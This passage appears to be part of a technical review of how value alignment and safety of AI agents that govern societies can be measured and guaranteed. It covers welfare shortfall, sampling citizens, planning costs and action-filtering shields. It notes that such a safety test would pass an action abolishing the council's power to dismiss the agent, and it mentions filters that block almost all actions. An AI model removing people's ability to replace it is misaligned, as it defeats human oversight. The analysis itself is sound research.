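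The shortfall also depends on which actions people have delegated. If the town council took X off the list, the shortfall of "always Y" under the average would drop from 10 to 0, though nobody's life would change. If the council instead added a budget with utilities of 9, 9 and 6, the shortfall would rise to 26.7. An agent with only one permitted action is always perfectly aligned. Decisions that people keep for themselves also affect the shortfall, because they help determine the outcome of each of the agent's actions. If a parliament wastes most of the money, the best attainable value falls, and the agent's shortfall may fall with it.

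Because the shortfall is measured against the best policy an agent can attain, an agent with few or poor options can easily score well. Shortfalls are therefore comparable only between agents with the same powers. To find out whether delegating more would help, one has to compare the values of 𝒲 directly.

### The same inequality for one person

According to *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a literature review, researchers studying whether AI systems share human values typically compare a model's outputs with the distribution of values in a human population or with one derived from theory. Most of this research does not measure a shortfall, and a close match is weak evidence of how well an agent decides. In the town, two residents prefer X and one prefers Z, so an agent that picks X with probability 2/3 and Z with probability 1/3 matches their first choices perfectly,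 but its shortfall is 7.8 under the average and 7.1 under the geometric mean.

The definition closest to Berdoz and Wattenhofer's is ε-value alignment, which Brown and colleagues introduced four years earlier. It requires the same inequality to hold in every state, but the reward comes from a single person. The inputs are that person's reward function, the robot's policy and a description of the environment, and the result is again a shortfall in units of discounted reward.

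Calculating the shortfall for each resident separately shows why a society needs some way of combining utilities. "Always X" has a shortfall of 0 for the first two residents and 30 for the third. No policy keeps all three shortfalls below 18.75, and the agent can reach that figure only by choosing X with probability 5/8 and Z with probability 3/8 each year. A definition that required a small shortfall for everyone would rule out every policy in the town.

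Brown and colleagues want to verify a robot's alignment with as few questions as possible, as in a driving test. Their probabilities therefore concern the test rather than the robot's sampling: one limits the chance that a misaligned robot passes, and the other limits the chance that an aligned robot fails. They show that observing actions is not enough to verify exact alignment. Asking about the robot's rewards, or which courses of events it prefers, can be enough if the robot consistently maximizes a reward built from features that the person also uses. This assumption is strong for a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

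### Scoring rules instead of agents

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) measure how well a norm, such as a tax rule, promotes a value, such as equality, in *Value alignment*. A preference function scores every possible step from one state to the next, from −1 to 1, by how much better the new state is with respect to that value. The norm's alignment is the average score over all steps of all possible paths. Berdoz and Wattenhofer objected to having to calculate this for every path, but Sierra and colleagues propose using a random sample of paths instead.

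One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players receive 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other gets nothing. One norm imposes a tax of 3 on a gain of 6 and 5 on a gain of 9. In simulations of ten rounds, this norm was the best aligned with a strict version of equality whenever one player always made the same move and the other played at random. But neither player receives the tax money, so mutual cooperation yields 3 each instead of 6, and the strict equality score does not measure that loss.

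That version of equality measures how much the relative gap between the players shrinks at each step. The sum of these changes depends only on the first and last states. Ten years of severe inequality therefore do not affect the score if the final year is equal, whereas every year counts toward the welfare shortfall.

In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) score the final state directly. They simulate 200 people who pay taxes and receive money back from a common fund. Ten of these people try to evade the taxes. A search program looks for the tax rates, payouts, fines and detection rate that give the highest score. For equality, the score is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. For fairness, it is twice the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth, minus 1.

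| Rules that the search optimized for | Equality score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |

Montes and Sierra conclude that the rules for equality are lax with evaders and make the two values very incompatible. The score of −0.28 is better than it looks, because it means that 36 percent of evaders ended up in the poorest fifth. If evading taxes had no effect on wealth, only 20 percent would end up there, and the score would be −0.6. The rules for fairness also push most law-abiding people into the lower half of the original wealth range, a drawback that the fairness score does not measure.

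These scores are easier to calculate than a shortfall, since nobody has to know the best attainable policy. But a low score could result from either bad rules or difficult circumstances. Someone also has to define each value as a formula. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, give the system's designer complete control over this step. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition starts from people's own preferences, although whoever chooses q still decides how much equality matters.

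### Misalignment as conflict between goals

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment in a population of people and AI systems as the probability that two randomly chosen members have conflicting goals. This definition doesn't use policies or outcomes. The inputs are each member's goal in a given area and a number from 0 to 1 for how likely each pair of goals is to conflict. To combine several areas, the paper weights each conflict by how much the two members care about the area, then averages over areas.

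If the town's agent joins the three residents as a fourth member and any two different budgets conflict completely, the score is the share of the six pairs whose members want different budgets. The table compares this score with each resident's shortfall and with Montes and Sierra's equality score, calculated here using the utilities as wealth.

| Measure | Agent chooses X | Agent chooses Y | Agent chooses Z |
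|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall for the first resident | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Shortfall for the second resident | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Shortfall for the third resident | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Equality score (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Conflict score (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Y has the worst conflict score because it is nobody's first choice, even though it is the best budget under the geometric mean. A graded measure of conflict would partly correct this, since Y's score would fall to 0.58 if it conflicted only half as much with X and Z. An agent with no goal would have the best score, 0.33, because Kierans and colleagues assume that having no goal conflicts with nothing. A low conflict score is therefore poor evidence that an agent would govern well.

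The conflict score is more useful for describing the society itself. Among the three residents alone it is 0.67, and no choice of budget changes that. It can also differ between areas, so an agent may agree with most people about roads but not about schools. A town could use these scores to delegate first the decisions on which its residents mostly want the same thing.

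## Proving that the gap is small: world model, sampled citizens and planning

Nobody can calculate the welfare shortfall for a whole country directly, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer put an upper limit on it. They describe an agent that decides by explicit calculation, add up every error the calculation can contain, and show that the total stays within the tolerance if the world model is accurate enough.

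### The existence theorem

The theorem covers any Social Markov Decision Process with a finite q, whatever tolerance ε and probability δ people choose. A probably approximately aligned policy exists if, for every state and action, the world model satisfies

D(p ‖ p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8 Δ𝒲²)

Here p stands for the true odds of the next states, p̂ for the world model's odds, and Δ𝒲 for the difference between the highest and lowest possible discounted totals, which is 90 in the town. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of odds approximates another:

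D(p ‖ p̂) = sum over all next states s′ of p(s′) × ln( p(s′) / p̂(s′) )

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose the town's road builder has a 30 percent chance of going bankrupt and the model's estimate is 29 percent. The divergence is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.29) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.71), or about 0.00024.

The divergence is infinite if the model rules out something that can happen, however rare. This makes the condition stricter than necessary, because the proof uses the divergence only to limit the total variation distance, the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability of any event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(D/2). A condition on the distance itself would let a model rule out a one-in-a-million event.

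### How the agent decides

The agent's method is an adaptation of sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) introduced in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. For each decision, the agent does the following:

1. For each action, it draws K possible next states from the world model. It asks n randomly chosen citizens, the assessors, for their utility in each state, combines the answers with W_q, and averages over the K states. This is its estimate of the action's reward.
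2. For each action, it draws C further next states. From each of them it repeats the whole procedure with one year less to look ahead, and keeps the score of the best action found there. The average of these scores, multiplied by γ, is its estimate of what the action is worth later.
3. It adds the two estimates and takes the action with the highest sum.

The repetition stops after H years, and everything beyond that counts as zero. A year later the agent starts again from the state society has actually reached.

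Written as a formula, the score of action a in state s with h years to look ahead is

Q̂ʰ(s, a) = average of W_q over K draws + γ × average over C draws of the highest Q̂ʰ⁻¹(s′, a′)

The procedure builds a tree of imagined futures whose size depends on K, C, H and the number of actions, but not on the number of states a society could be in. Kearns and colleagues realized that a small sample can give a very poor estimate of the odds of each next state and still give a good estimate of the average value, which is all the agent needs to decide. They assumed that the agent could sample next states from the true odds and knew the rewards. Berdoz and Wattenhofer drop both assumptions.

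### Where the errors come from

A single year of the town shows how the estimates go wrong. Suppose the road contract leads to X with probability 0.7 and to Z with probability 0.3, and welfare is the average utility. The table adds the errors one at a time.

| Calculation | Reward of the road contract |
|---|---|
| True odds, all three residents | 5.63 |
| True odds, only the first and third residents | 4.70 |
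| The same two residents, but the model gives X a probability of 0.65 | 4.65 |
| The same two residents and model, but ten draws, of which six happen to be X | 4.60 |

The same two residents give Y an average of 5.5, although its true average is 5.33. So the agent picks Y and loses 0.3 points a year compared with the road contract. Most of this loss comes from the choice of residents.

The proof splits the error in the same way. Sampling citizens, using an inaccurate model and taking a limited number of draws each add error to the estimated reward. The model and the draws also add error to the estimated value of later years, and cutting off the future after H years adds another. Because each year's estimate includes the next year's, the errors accumulate. If e is the sum of the errors made at one level of the tree, the final score of any action is off by at most about e / (1 − γ).

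Acting on these scores causes a further loss. If every score is within α of the truth, the chosen action can be worse than the best one by at most 2α, because the best action may be scored α too low and the chosen one α too high. The agent can repeat this mistake every year, so the shortfall can reach 2α / (1 − γ).

Together, these two steps multiply an error at one level by 2 / (1 − γ)², which is 200 when γ is 0.9. Errors in the world model are multiplied by ten times as much, because a wrong probability distorts the estimated value of the whole future that follows as well as next year's welfare, and the value of that future can vary over a range ten times as wide as welfare in a single year.

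The scores also have to be accurate everywhere in the tree at once, because one bad estimate deep inside it can spoil the result. The chance of each error must therefore be tiny. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an average of K draws is off by at least a given amount shrinks exponentially as K grows, so K has to grow only slightly faster than H.

### Estimating welfare from a sample of citizens

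The number of assessors the agent needs depends strongly on q. The average is the easy case because no single person can change the average of a large sample by much. If utilities run from 1 to 10, about 15,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average within 0.1 points with 95 percent confidence, however large the population is.

For other values of q, Berdoz and Wattenhofer derive a separate bound for each part of the range. The table applies their bounds to a country of 10 million people, again with an error of at most 0.1 points and 95 percent confidence. For comparison, the right column gives a rougher calculation that uses the normal approximation for large samples and assumes the least favourable spread of utilities, in which some people are at 1 and everyone else is at 10.

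| Measure | Assessors by their bound | Assessors by the large-sample approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Average (q = 1) | 14,900 | 7,800 |
| Geometric mean (q = 0) | 99,000 | 13,000 |
| q = −1 | 3.7 million | 35,000 |
| q = −2 | 9.7 million | 140,000 |
| Minimum | 9.5 million | 9.5 million |

Low values of q are harder because a few very badly off people then strongly affect welfare, and a sample contains only a handful of them. For q = −2, the least favourable country has about one person in 200 at the bottom of the scale.

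But much of the increase in the middle column comes from the proof. The bound requires more people for q = −2 than for the minimum. It also jumps from 14,900 people at q = 1 to about 1.3 million at q = 0.99, although the two formulas give almost the same welfare. Much better results seem possible on a scale that starts well above zero, although Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the poor results for q other than 1 hard to improve.

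The minimum is harder to estimate from a sample. If one person is worse off than everybody else, a sample of n people out of N misses that person with probability 1 − n/N, and a better formula cannot fix this. This is why the theorem excludes infinite values of q. But the difficulty depends on only one person being that badly off. If 1 percent of the population shared the lowest utility, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with 95 percent probability.

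Utilities near zero cause a separate problem for the geometric mean, which economists also call Nash welfare. Cousins considers two groups. Everyone in the first has a utility of 1. In the second, a share p of people have a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. The geometric mean of the two group averages is √p, which rises steeply near zero. If 4 people in 10,000 have a utility of 1, it is 0.02. Someone who samples only zeros cannot tell this case from p = 0. Estimating the geometric mean within ε with probability 1 − δ therefore requires sampling at least about ln(1/δ) / (4ε²) people from the second group. For an error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, that is 7,500 people, while about 300 would be enough to estimate p itself within 0.01 when p is close to zero.

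Reducing the second group's weight from one half to one quarter raises the number to about 19 million, and it grows without limit as the weight shrinks further. Berdoz and Wattenhofer avoid this problem by requiring the lowest possible utility to be above zero unless q is 1. The town's scale meets this requirement, but where a scale begins is arbitrary, and here it determines whether a survey can work at all.

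Cousins's remedy is to measure harm instead of welfare, by applying power means with q of at least 1 to people's losses. The error in the result is then at most the largest error in any group's average. However, harm and welfare measures generally rank outcomes differently, so a society that cares about Nash welfare cannot simply switch to measuring harm.

### What the guarantee costs

Suppose the agent has three actions, δ is 0.05, and the tolerance is 10 percent of the range of possible totals, or 9 points in the town. Berdoz and Wattenhofer reserve part of this tolerance for the world model's errors and divide the rest equally among four other sources of error: the sampled citizens, the draws for next year, the draws for later years, and the cut-off after H years. With a perfect model and a γ of 0.9, each of these four is allowed an error of at most 0.00125 times the utility range, or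 about a hundredth of a point on a scale from 1 to 10.

The table gives the resulting requirements for three discount factors. All rows below the second assume a perfect world model and use the average as the measure of welfare.

| Requirement | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence of the world model must be below | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| So no event's probability may be off by more than | 0.00625 | 0.00025 | 0.0000025 |
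| Years to look ahead (H) | 8 | 64 | 895 |
| Draws per action for next year's welfare (K) | 2.6 million | 760 million | 1.5 trillion |
| Calls to the world model per decision, roughly | 10⁵⁵ | 10⁷²⁰ | 10¹⁴⁸⁹⁰ |
| Assessors in a population of 10 million | 34% | 99.3% | All but a few dozen people |

No computer will ever carry out these calculations. A machine making a billion billion calls every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10³⁶. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call their policy "computable" only because the amount of computation it needs does not depend on the number of possible states, and they do not claim it is efficient.

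So many assessors are needed because the same people have to represent the country in every imagined state. For a single state, 1.1 million of the 10 million would be enough to stay within the error budget with 95 percent confidence. The rest keep the estimates accurate in more than 10⁷⁰⁰ states at once. Each assessor would also have to rate every state, so in practice a statistical model would have to predict their ratings, and its errors would need their own budget.

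The demands on the world model are just as severe. For γ = 0.9, if the true bankruptcy risk is 30 percent, a model of the road builder would have to estimate it at between 29.98 and 30.02 percent. Estimating a probability this precisely requires records of roughly 15 million comparable contracts. The condition also applies to every action in every state, including crises that have never occurred.

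### How much of the cost is real

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An agent with a poor model can still choose well, for instance when the best option is so much better than the others that moderate errors do not change the ranking. Some of the conditions' strictness comes from how the proof works.

A small part of it is a factor of 2 in the step that converts errors in probabilities into errors in averages. If two probability distributions differ by at most t on any event, the average of a quantity differs between them by at most t times the quantity's range, but Berdoz and Wattenhofer allow for twice as much. Without this factor, the permitted divergence would be four times as high.

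A larger part comes from combining the model's errors with those of a year-by-year choice. Suppose instead that the agent could find the exact best policy for its model. For any fixed policy, the value under the model and the true value differ by at most t / (1 − γ)² times the utility range. The agent may overrate its own policy and underrate the best one by this amount each, so its policy's true value is at most twice this amount below the best. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 10 percent, the model's probabilities may be off by up to 0.005, which is 20 times the theorem's limit. About 32,000 contracts would be enough to estimate the bankruptcy risk this accurately.

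No proof can relax the requirement much further. Suppose two policies both keep everyone at the highest utility, but one carries a 1.1 percent chance each year that everyone falls permanently to the lowest. A model that omits this risk rates the policies equally, so the agent may pick the risky one, and its shortfall is then 10 percent of the range. A governing agent with this discount factor therefore needs to know the risk of permanent disaster to within about a percentage point for every action it might take.

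Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge these limits. In most realistic settings, current knowledge determines how accurate the model is, and that accuracy determines the smallest tolerance that can be guaranteed. With γ = 0.9, their guarantee becomes empty once some event's probability may be off by 0.0025, because the tolerance then covers the entire range from the best possible outcome to the worst. Nobody can measure the model's accuracy exactly, either. Berdoz and Wattenhofer conclude that such policies are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions, since the agent would be maximizing "a dubious approximation of social welfare". They propose a more modest use of the same calculation, which is to screen out another agent's most dangerous actions.

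### Cheaper planning

Kearns and colleagues proved that some of the computation needed to look ahead is unavoidable. If exactly one of the final branches in a tree of decisions brings a reward, a planner that can only simulate one step at a time has to search for that branch. With two actions, the number of simulations grows at least as fast as 2ᴴ. With three actions, a γ of 0.9 and a branch that leads to the highest utility forever, a tolerance of 10 percent requires on the order of 10¹⁰ simulations. The gap between 10¹⁰ and 10⁷²⁰ leaves plenty of room for better methods, and Kearns and colleagues described closing this kind of gap as an open problem.

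They also suggested ways to reduce the computation. Drawing fewer samples for distant years, whose errors matter less because of discounting, reduces the amount of computation to roughly its square root. Merging identical states helps even more when there are few distinct states. The town has only three, so each year of its tree would need only three branches. Merging would rarely help for a whole country, because two of its imagined futures will almost never be identical.

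*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) avoids the branching by drawing one shared pool of possible states for each future year and using it to evaluate every action. If a state is twice as likely under an action as in the distribution from which the pool is drawn, it counts double for that action. When all actions are listed and the model is exact, the number of draws grows like R²d²T⁵ / ε², apart from constants and logarithms, where R is the largest reward, T is the number of years and ε is the permitted loss from a single decision. The overlap ratio d is the largest factor by which any action can raise a state's probability above its probability in the pool's distribution. For 64 years, an overlap ratio of 10 and a permitted loss of a tenth of the utility range, this comes to about 10¹³ draws instead of 10⁷²⁰.

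This does not contradict the lower bound. The planner needs a formula for the probability of each state, not just a simulator, and the futures hardly overlap in the search for a single rewarding branch. The overlap ratio is also a problem for a governing agent, because in one of Lev-Yehudi and Indelman's examples it grows like T raised to the number of variables that describe the state. A description of a country that includes every person's circumstances has millions of variables. In Lev-Yehudi and Indelman's tests, which include landing a simulated spacecraft and moving a robot arm, the planner did at least as well as tree-based ones in most comparisons, but these tests involved only six to ten variables.

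The agent can also save effort by choosing from a limited list of policies. Suppose a government has 1,000 written programmes, each of which says what to do in every situation. To evaluate one, the agent simulates a future under it, picks a year at random with probability proportional to its discount weight, so that nearer years are more likely, and asks one random citizen to rate that year. If welfare is the average utility, the expected rating is proportional to the programme's expected discounted social welfare. Averaging about 2,100 ratings per programme, or 2.1 million in total, puts all 1,000 estimates within 5 percent of the rating range from their true values, with 95 percent confidence. The programme with the highest estimate then falls short of the best one on the list by at most 10 percent of that range.

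Each citizen answers at most one question, and an ordinary computer can easily do the calculation. But the guarantee covers only today's starting state and the policies on the list, and it still assumes a perfect world model. It also works only for the average, since a single person's rating doesn't show how unequal a state is.

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) develops the statistics of such sampling for yes-or-no issues. Each data point is one random person's view on one random issue, and issues that matter more come up more often. A decision-maker uses these views to settle all issues at once, but can choose only from a set of permitted combinations of decisions, such as approving only construction projects that are compatible with each other. The quality of a combination is the average share of people who agree with its decision on an issue.

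The required sample grows roughly in proportion to v / ε² and does not depend on the size of the population. Here v is the VC dimension of the set of permitted combinations, a standard measure of complexity in learning theory. It is the largest number of issues for which the permitted combinations include every possible set of decisions. If a town can decide 20 issues independently, v is 20, but if all its options follow from one or two underlying choices, v is much smaller. With a large enough sample, the permitted combination that agrees with the most sampled views is, with high probability, within 2ε of the best permitted one.

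The result supports asking many people a few questions each, rather than questioning a few people at length. But agreement is a much cruder measure than welfare, because it ignores how much each person has at stake. Qiu also shows that when issues have three or more possible answers and all combinations are permitted, no sample-based method can satisfy probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions and also make decisions that stabilize as the sample grows.

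### Planning for a model that may be wrong

None of these savings makes the world model more accurate. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner, Robust Sparse Sampling, for a model whose error is within a given limit ρ, measured by total variation distance. It builds the same kind of tree but values each action by the worst outcome probabilities within that limit. The method assumes that there is a state of permanent failure with no further reward, so the worst case moves a probability of up to ρ from the best outcomes to this state.

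Suppose a policy keeps the town's average utility 5.33 points above the bottom of the scale every year, which is worth 53.3 with γ = 0.9. The cautious value is 48.9 if ρ is 0.01 and 28.1 if ρ is 0.1. The true value cannot be lower than the cautious value as long as ρ is an upper limit on the model's error. In two simulated test environments where the model was wrong, the planner had far fewer catastrophic failures and higher average rewards than ordinary sparse sampling.

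Shazman and colleagues prove that their planner comes within any chosen ε of the best cautious value, for any ρ above zero, even with models far too inaccurate for Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem. However, the policy that is best for the worst case may achieve much less than the best policy for the actual society. An agent could therefore meet this standard and still have a large welfare shortfall, because it gave up good options to guard against disasters that could not happen under the true probabilities. The number of simulations also still grows exponentially with the number of years planned ahead, and someone still has to justify the value of ρ from data or expert knowledge.

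## A weaker guarantee: excluding decisions that leave no good future

Berdoz and Wattenhofer also use their planner to screen the actions of another agent, which may be a black box such as a large language model. They call a state destructive if no policy can achieve an expected discounted social welfare of at least ω (omega) from there, however pleasant the state is at first. A policy is δ-ω-safe if, in every state s, any action it might take satisfies

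E[ max 𝒲^π′(s′) ] ≥ ω

with probability at least 1 − δ. The maximum is over all policies π′ that could take over from the next state, s′. As before, δ allows for unlucky samples.

This guarantee is much weaker than near-optimality because it requires only that a future worth at least ω remain possible, not that the agent do nearly as well as the best policy. "Always Z" has a shortfall of 23.3 under the average, but it is safe for any ω up to 63.3 because the town could switch to X the following year.

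### How the restriction works

Suppose the town's agent gets a fourth option, which is to sell the waterworks and share out the money. Everyone has a utility of 10 this year and 1.5 in every later year, whatever the agent does next. The town measures welfare by the average and sets ω at 30, which corresponds to an average utility of 3 a year. The restriction has three steps:

1. The planner estimates each action's score Q*(s, a), the value of taking that action now and following the best policy afterwards.
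2. The agent keeps only actions that score at least γω + U_max + α, where U_max is the highest possible utility and α is a margin for error.
3. The agent chooses among the remaining actions in the same proportions as before.

The threshold follows from the definition of the score:

- Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[ max 𝒲^π′(s′) ], so an action is safe exactly when Q*(s, a) ≥ r(s, a) + γω.
- The reward r(s, a) is at most U_max and the estimate is off by at most α, so an estimated score of γω + U_max + α is enough.

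In the town, the threshold is 0.9 × 30 + 10 = 37, plus the margin. Selling the waterworks scores only 10 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.5, so the agent can't choose it. X scores 63.3, Y 62.3 and Z 61, so all three remain available if the margin is small.

The paper's formula for the third step contains a misprint. Suppose the original agent picks X with probability 0.5, Y with 0.3 and the sale with 0.2. The kept actions, X and Y, have a total probability of 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.625 for X and 0.375 for Y. The printed formula instead divides by one minus the kept probability, or 0.2, which gives 2.5 and 1.5. The misprint doesn't affect the theorem, because the theorem depends only on which actions remain.

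Using U_max in place of the actual reward is cautious, but it disadvantages short-term sacrifices. Suppose an austerity budget gives everyone 1 this year and makes 3.9 the best attainable level from then on. It scores 36.1 and fails, although it leaves a future worth 39. A budget that gives everyone 10 this year and 3 from then on scores 37 and would pass if no margin were required, although it leaves a future worth only 30. The planner already estimates the value of the future, and comparing that estimate alone with ω would avoid this bias.

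### How good the model has to be

The margin adds up the planner's possible errors:

α = 2ΔU d′ / (1 − γ)² + sampling error + γᴴΔU / (1 − γ)

ΔU is the range of utilities, H is the number of years the planner looks ahead, and d′ is √(d/2) for small errors, where d is the world model's largest divergence for any action in any state. The theorem holds for any model and any number of draws or assessors. A worse model raises the margin, so fewer actions pass, but the guarantee still holds as long as people do not underestimate d.

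In the town, the model's part of the margin is 1,800 × d′. X is 26.3 points above the threshold, so if there are no other errors and X's own score is right, X remains allowed until d′ reaches 0.0146. This corresponds to a divergence of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 3,400 times the 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ that near-optimality requires at a tolerance of 10 percent. To estimate the road builder's bankruptcy risk this accurately, the town would need records of about 4,500 comparable contracts instead of 15 million. If the model also underrates X by the full margin, the divergence limit falls to about 1 × 10⁻⁴.

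Even this looser requirement is hard to meet. No action can score more than 100, so once d′ exceeds 0.035, no action passes in any state. Because d is the largest error for any action, one poorly understood action raises the margin for all of them. A town would benefit from removing such actions from the list before testing.

Computation also remains a problem, because even with a perfect model and every resident surveyed, the sampled tree needs more than 10¹³⁰ calls to the model before X meets the threshold. However, an action is safe if even one known policy achieves ω afterwards, so the planner can do far less computation by simulating a single fallback policy, such as "always X", instead of searching for the best one. About 600 simulated futures are enough to be 95 percent confident of not overestimating the fallback's value by more than 5 percent of the range. A poor fallback would,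 however, lead the town to reject some safe actions.

### What a safe agent can still do

Suppose another budget funds nothing for a year, which puts everyone at 1 but does no lasting damage. It scores 1 + 0.9 × 63.3 = 58 and passes. An agent could choose this budget every year and remain safe for an ω of 30, because a good future would always still be available, but the agent would deliver a total of 10, the lowest possible value.

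The guarantee is therefore only useful if people can replace the agent, and the calculation assumes they can. A decision that abolished the council's right to dismiss the agent would pass the test, because better policies would still exist even though the council could no longer switch to them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee is what *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls local, which means that a safe way to continue very likely exists after each action. The paper distinguishes this from a global guarantee, which limits the risk an agent runs if it always follows the rules.

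The guarantee also holds only on average over chance. A budget that works like X but has some probability of leaving everyone at 1 forever scores 63.3 minus 53.3 times that probability. The table shows how high that probability can be at different values of ω before the budget fails, and how far the model's probabilities can be off before X itself fails.

| ω | Threshold without margin | Largest risk of permanent ruin that passes with a perfect model | Model error that X survives |
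|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37 | 49.4% | 1.46 percentage points |
| 40 | 46 | 32.5% | 0.96 points |
| 50 | 55 | 15.6% | 0.46 points |
| 55 | 59.5 | 7.2% | 0.21 points |

A higher ω blocks more gambles but requires a better model. A more direct remedy would be to limit the probability of reaching a destructive state, instead of averaging good and bad states together. In an example from *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), an agent that always acted on its own had the higher average reward but too great a risk of very bad outcomes, so the only acceptable policy was one that referred uncertain cases to others.

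Limiting the risk of each action is still not enough, because risks accumulate. At an ω of 30, a budget with a 10 percent risk of ruin passes every year, and an agent that keeps choosing it has a 65 percent chance of ruining the town within ten years. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in simulations where an agent made up to 25 choices and a bad one could end the run in an explosion. Explosions were common even when a filter with access to the true risks rejected every action with a risk above 10 percent. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk of explosion up to 25 times has a 93 percent chance of causing one before it finishes.

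Researchers call such a filter a shield if it blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and avoid interfering with every agent that would stay within the limit anyway. Suppose people accept a 50 percent risk of disaster, and a coin toss leads to one of two situations, each with a reckless action that ends in certain disaster. An agent that is reckless in only one situation stays within the limit, but an agent that is reckless in both always causes a disaster. The shield has information only about the situation that occurs, so it cannot tell these agents apart. Allowing both reckless actions lets the risk reach 100 percent, while blocking either one interferes with an agent whose total risk was acceptable. Heck and colleagues construct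 shields that guarantee the limit by using the history of the agent's choices, but these shields can need a large record of past decisions to allow more of the agent's actions.

The probability δ accumulates in a similar way, since it applies to each decision. If δ is 0.05 and errors are independent, the chance that 20 yearly decisions all meet the condition is only 36 percent. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) likewise states that its guarantee can weaken quickly over longer periods. This is the easiest of the problems to fix. The margin depends on δ only through the square root of a logarithm, so a town can make δ tiny with little increase in the margin.

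### When no action passes

If every action fails, the restricted policy stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer add that, with high probability, society is then not in a destructive state. This does not follow, because the guarantee for the previous action covered only an average. In the ruin example, the agent stops because the disaster has happened and every action now scores 10.

When an agent governs, doing nothing is also a decision. If the town passes no budget, the bus line and the road may both close, which could be worse than anything the agent proposed. The list of actions should therefore include doing nothing, with its own score. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield that always leaves the agent an option. If no action is safe enough, the shield allows those closest to the safest one available. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*,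 the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Under that standard, a town in decline could still act, provided the action did not make things worse.

Such filters are often too cautious. Bengio and colleagues consider many theories of how the world works, keep those that are plausible given the data, and reject an action if any of them predicts too high a risk. The true theory only has to be among the candidates, so nobody needs to know in advance how wrong the model is. But in their simulations, the most cautious settings rejected almost every action, and the researchers list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

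### Other quantitative safety guarantees

Constrained reinforcement learning, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers in its chapter on safety, trains an agent to maximize its reward while respecting hard constraints or a limit on some separate cost. Such a limit applies to the agent's own actions. If the cost were the number of years in which average utility is below 3, the agent that funds nothing would soon exceed the limit. However, agents in this field usually learn by trial and error, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer rule out for a society. Their method resembles action masking, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as letting an agent choose only provably safe actions.

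Berdoz and Wattenhofer wrote in 2024 that existing planning methods mostly assumed a perfect model. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead build a shield from a fixed set of past observations. They put an interval around each probability and block actions whose worst-case risk is too high. If 30 percent of 1,000 recorded road builders went bankrupt, their formula gives an interval from about 26 to 34 percent at 95 percent confidence. In most of their tests on four benchmark problems, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved average and worst-case performance. Since each action has its own intervals, a lack of data about one action need not block the others. But people must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and the method doesn't account for risks the agent has already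 taken.

A floor under total welfare also does not protect any particular person, such as the third resident under "always X". *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives methods that maximize total utility while limiting harm to individuals or groups. The town could combine such a limit with ω, but it would then have to agree on what counts as harm.

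*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest proposal of this kind. It defines "guaranteed safe AI" by three parts: a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's restriction fits this definition, with ω as the specification and the planner as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. A floor like ω can be satisfied in this way, unlike a goal of maximizing welfare. They also want societies to settle acceptable risks by collective deliberation, which here would mean choosing ω, δ and q.

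Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of social behaviour cannot be as rigorous as models of machines. They suggest, among other things, allowing for a set of possible human behaviours and verifying the system against each. They also give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and the second is that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. The second reply works better for deliberate takeovers than for governing, because an agent can wreck an economy without understanding it.

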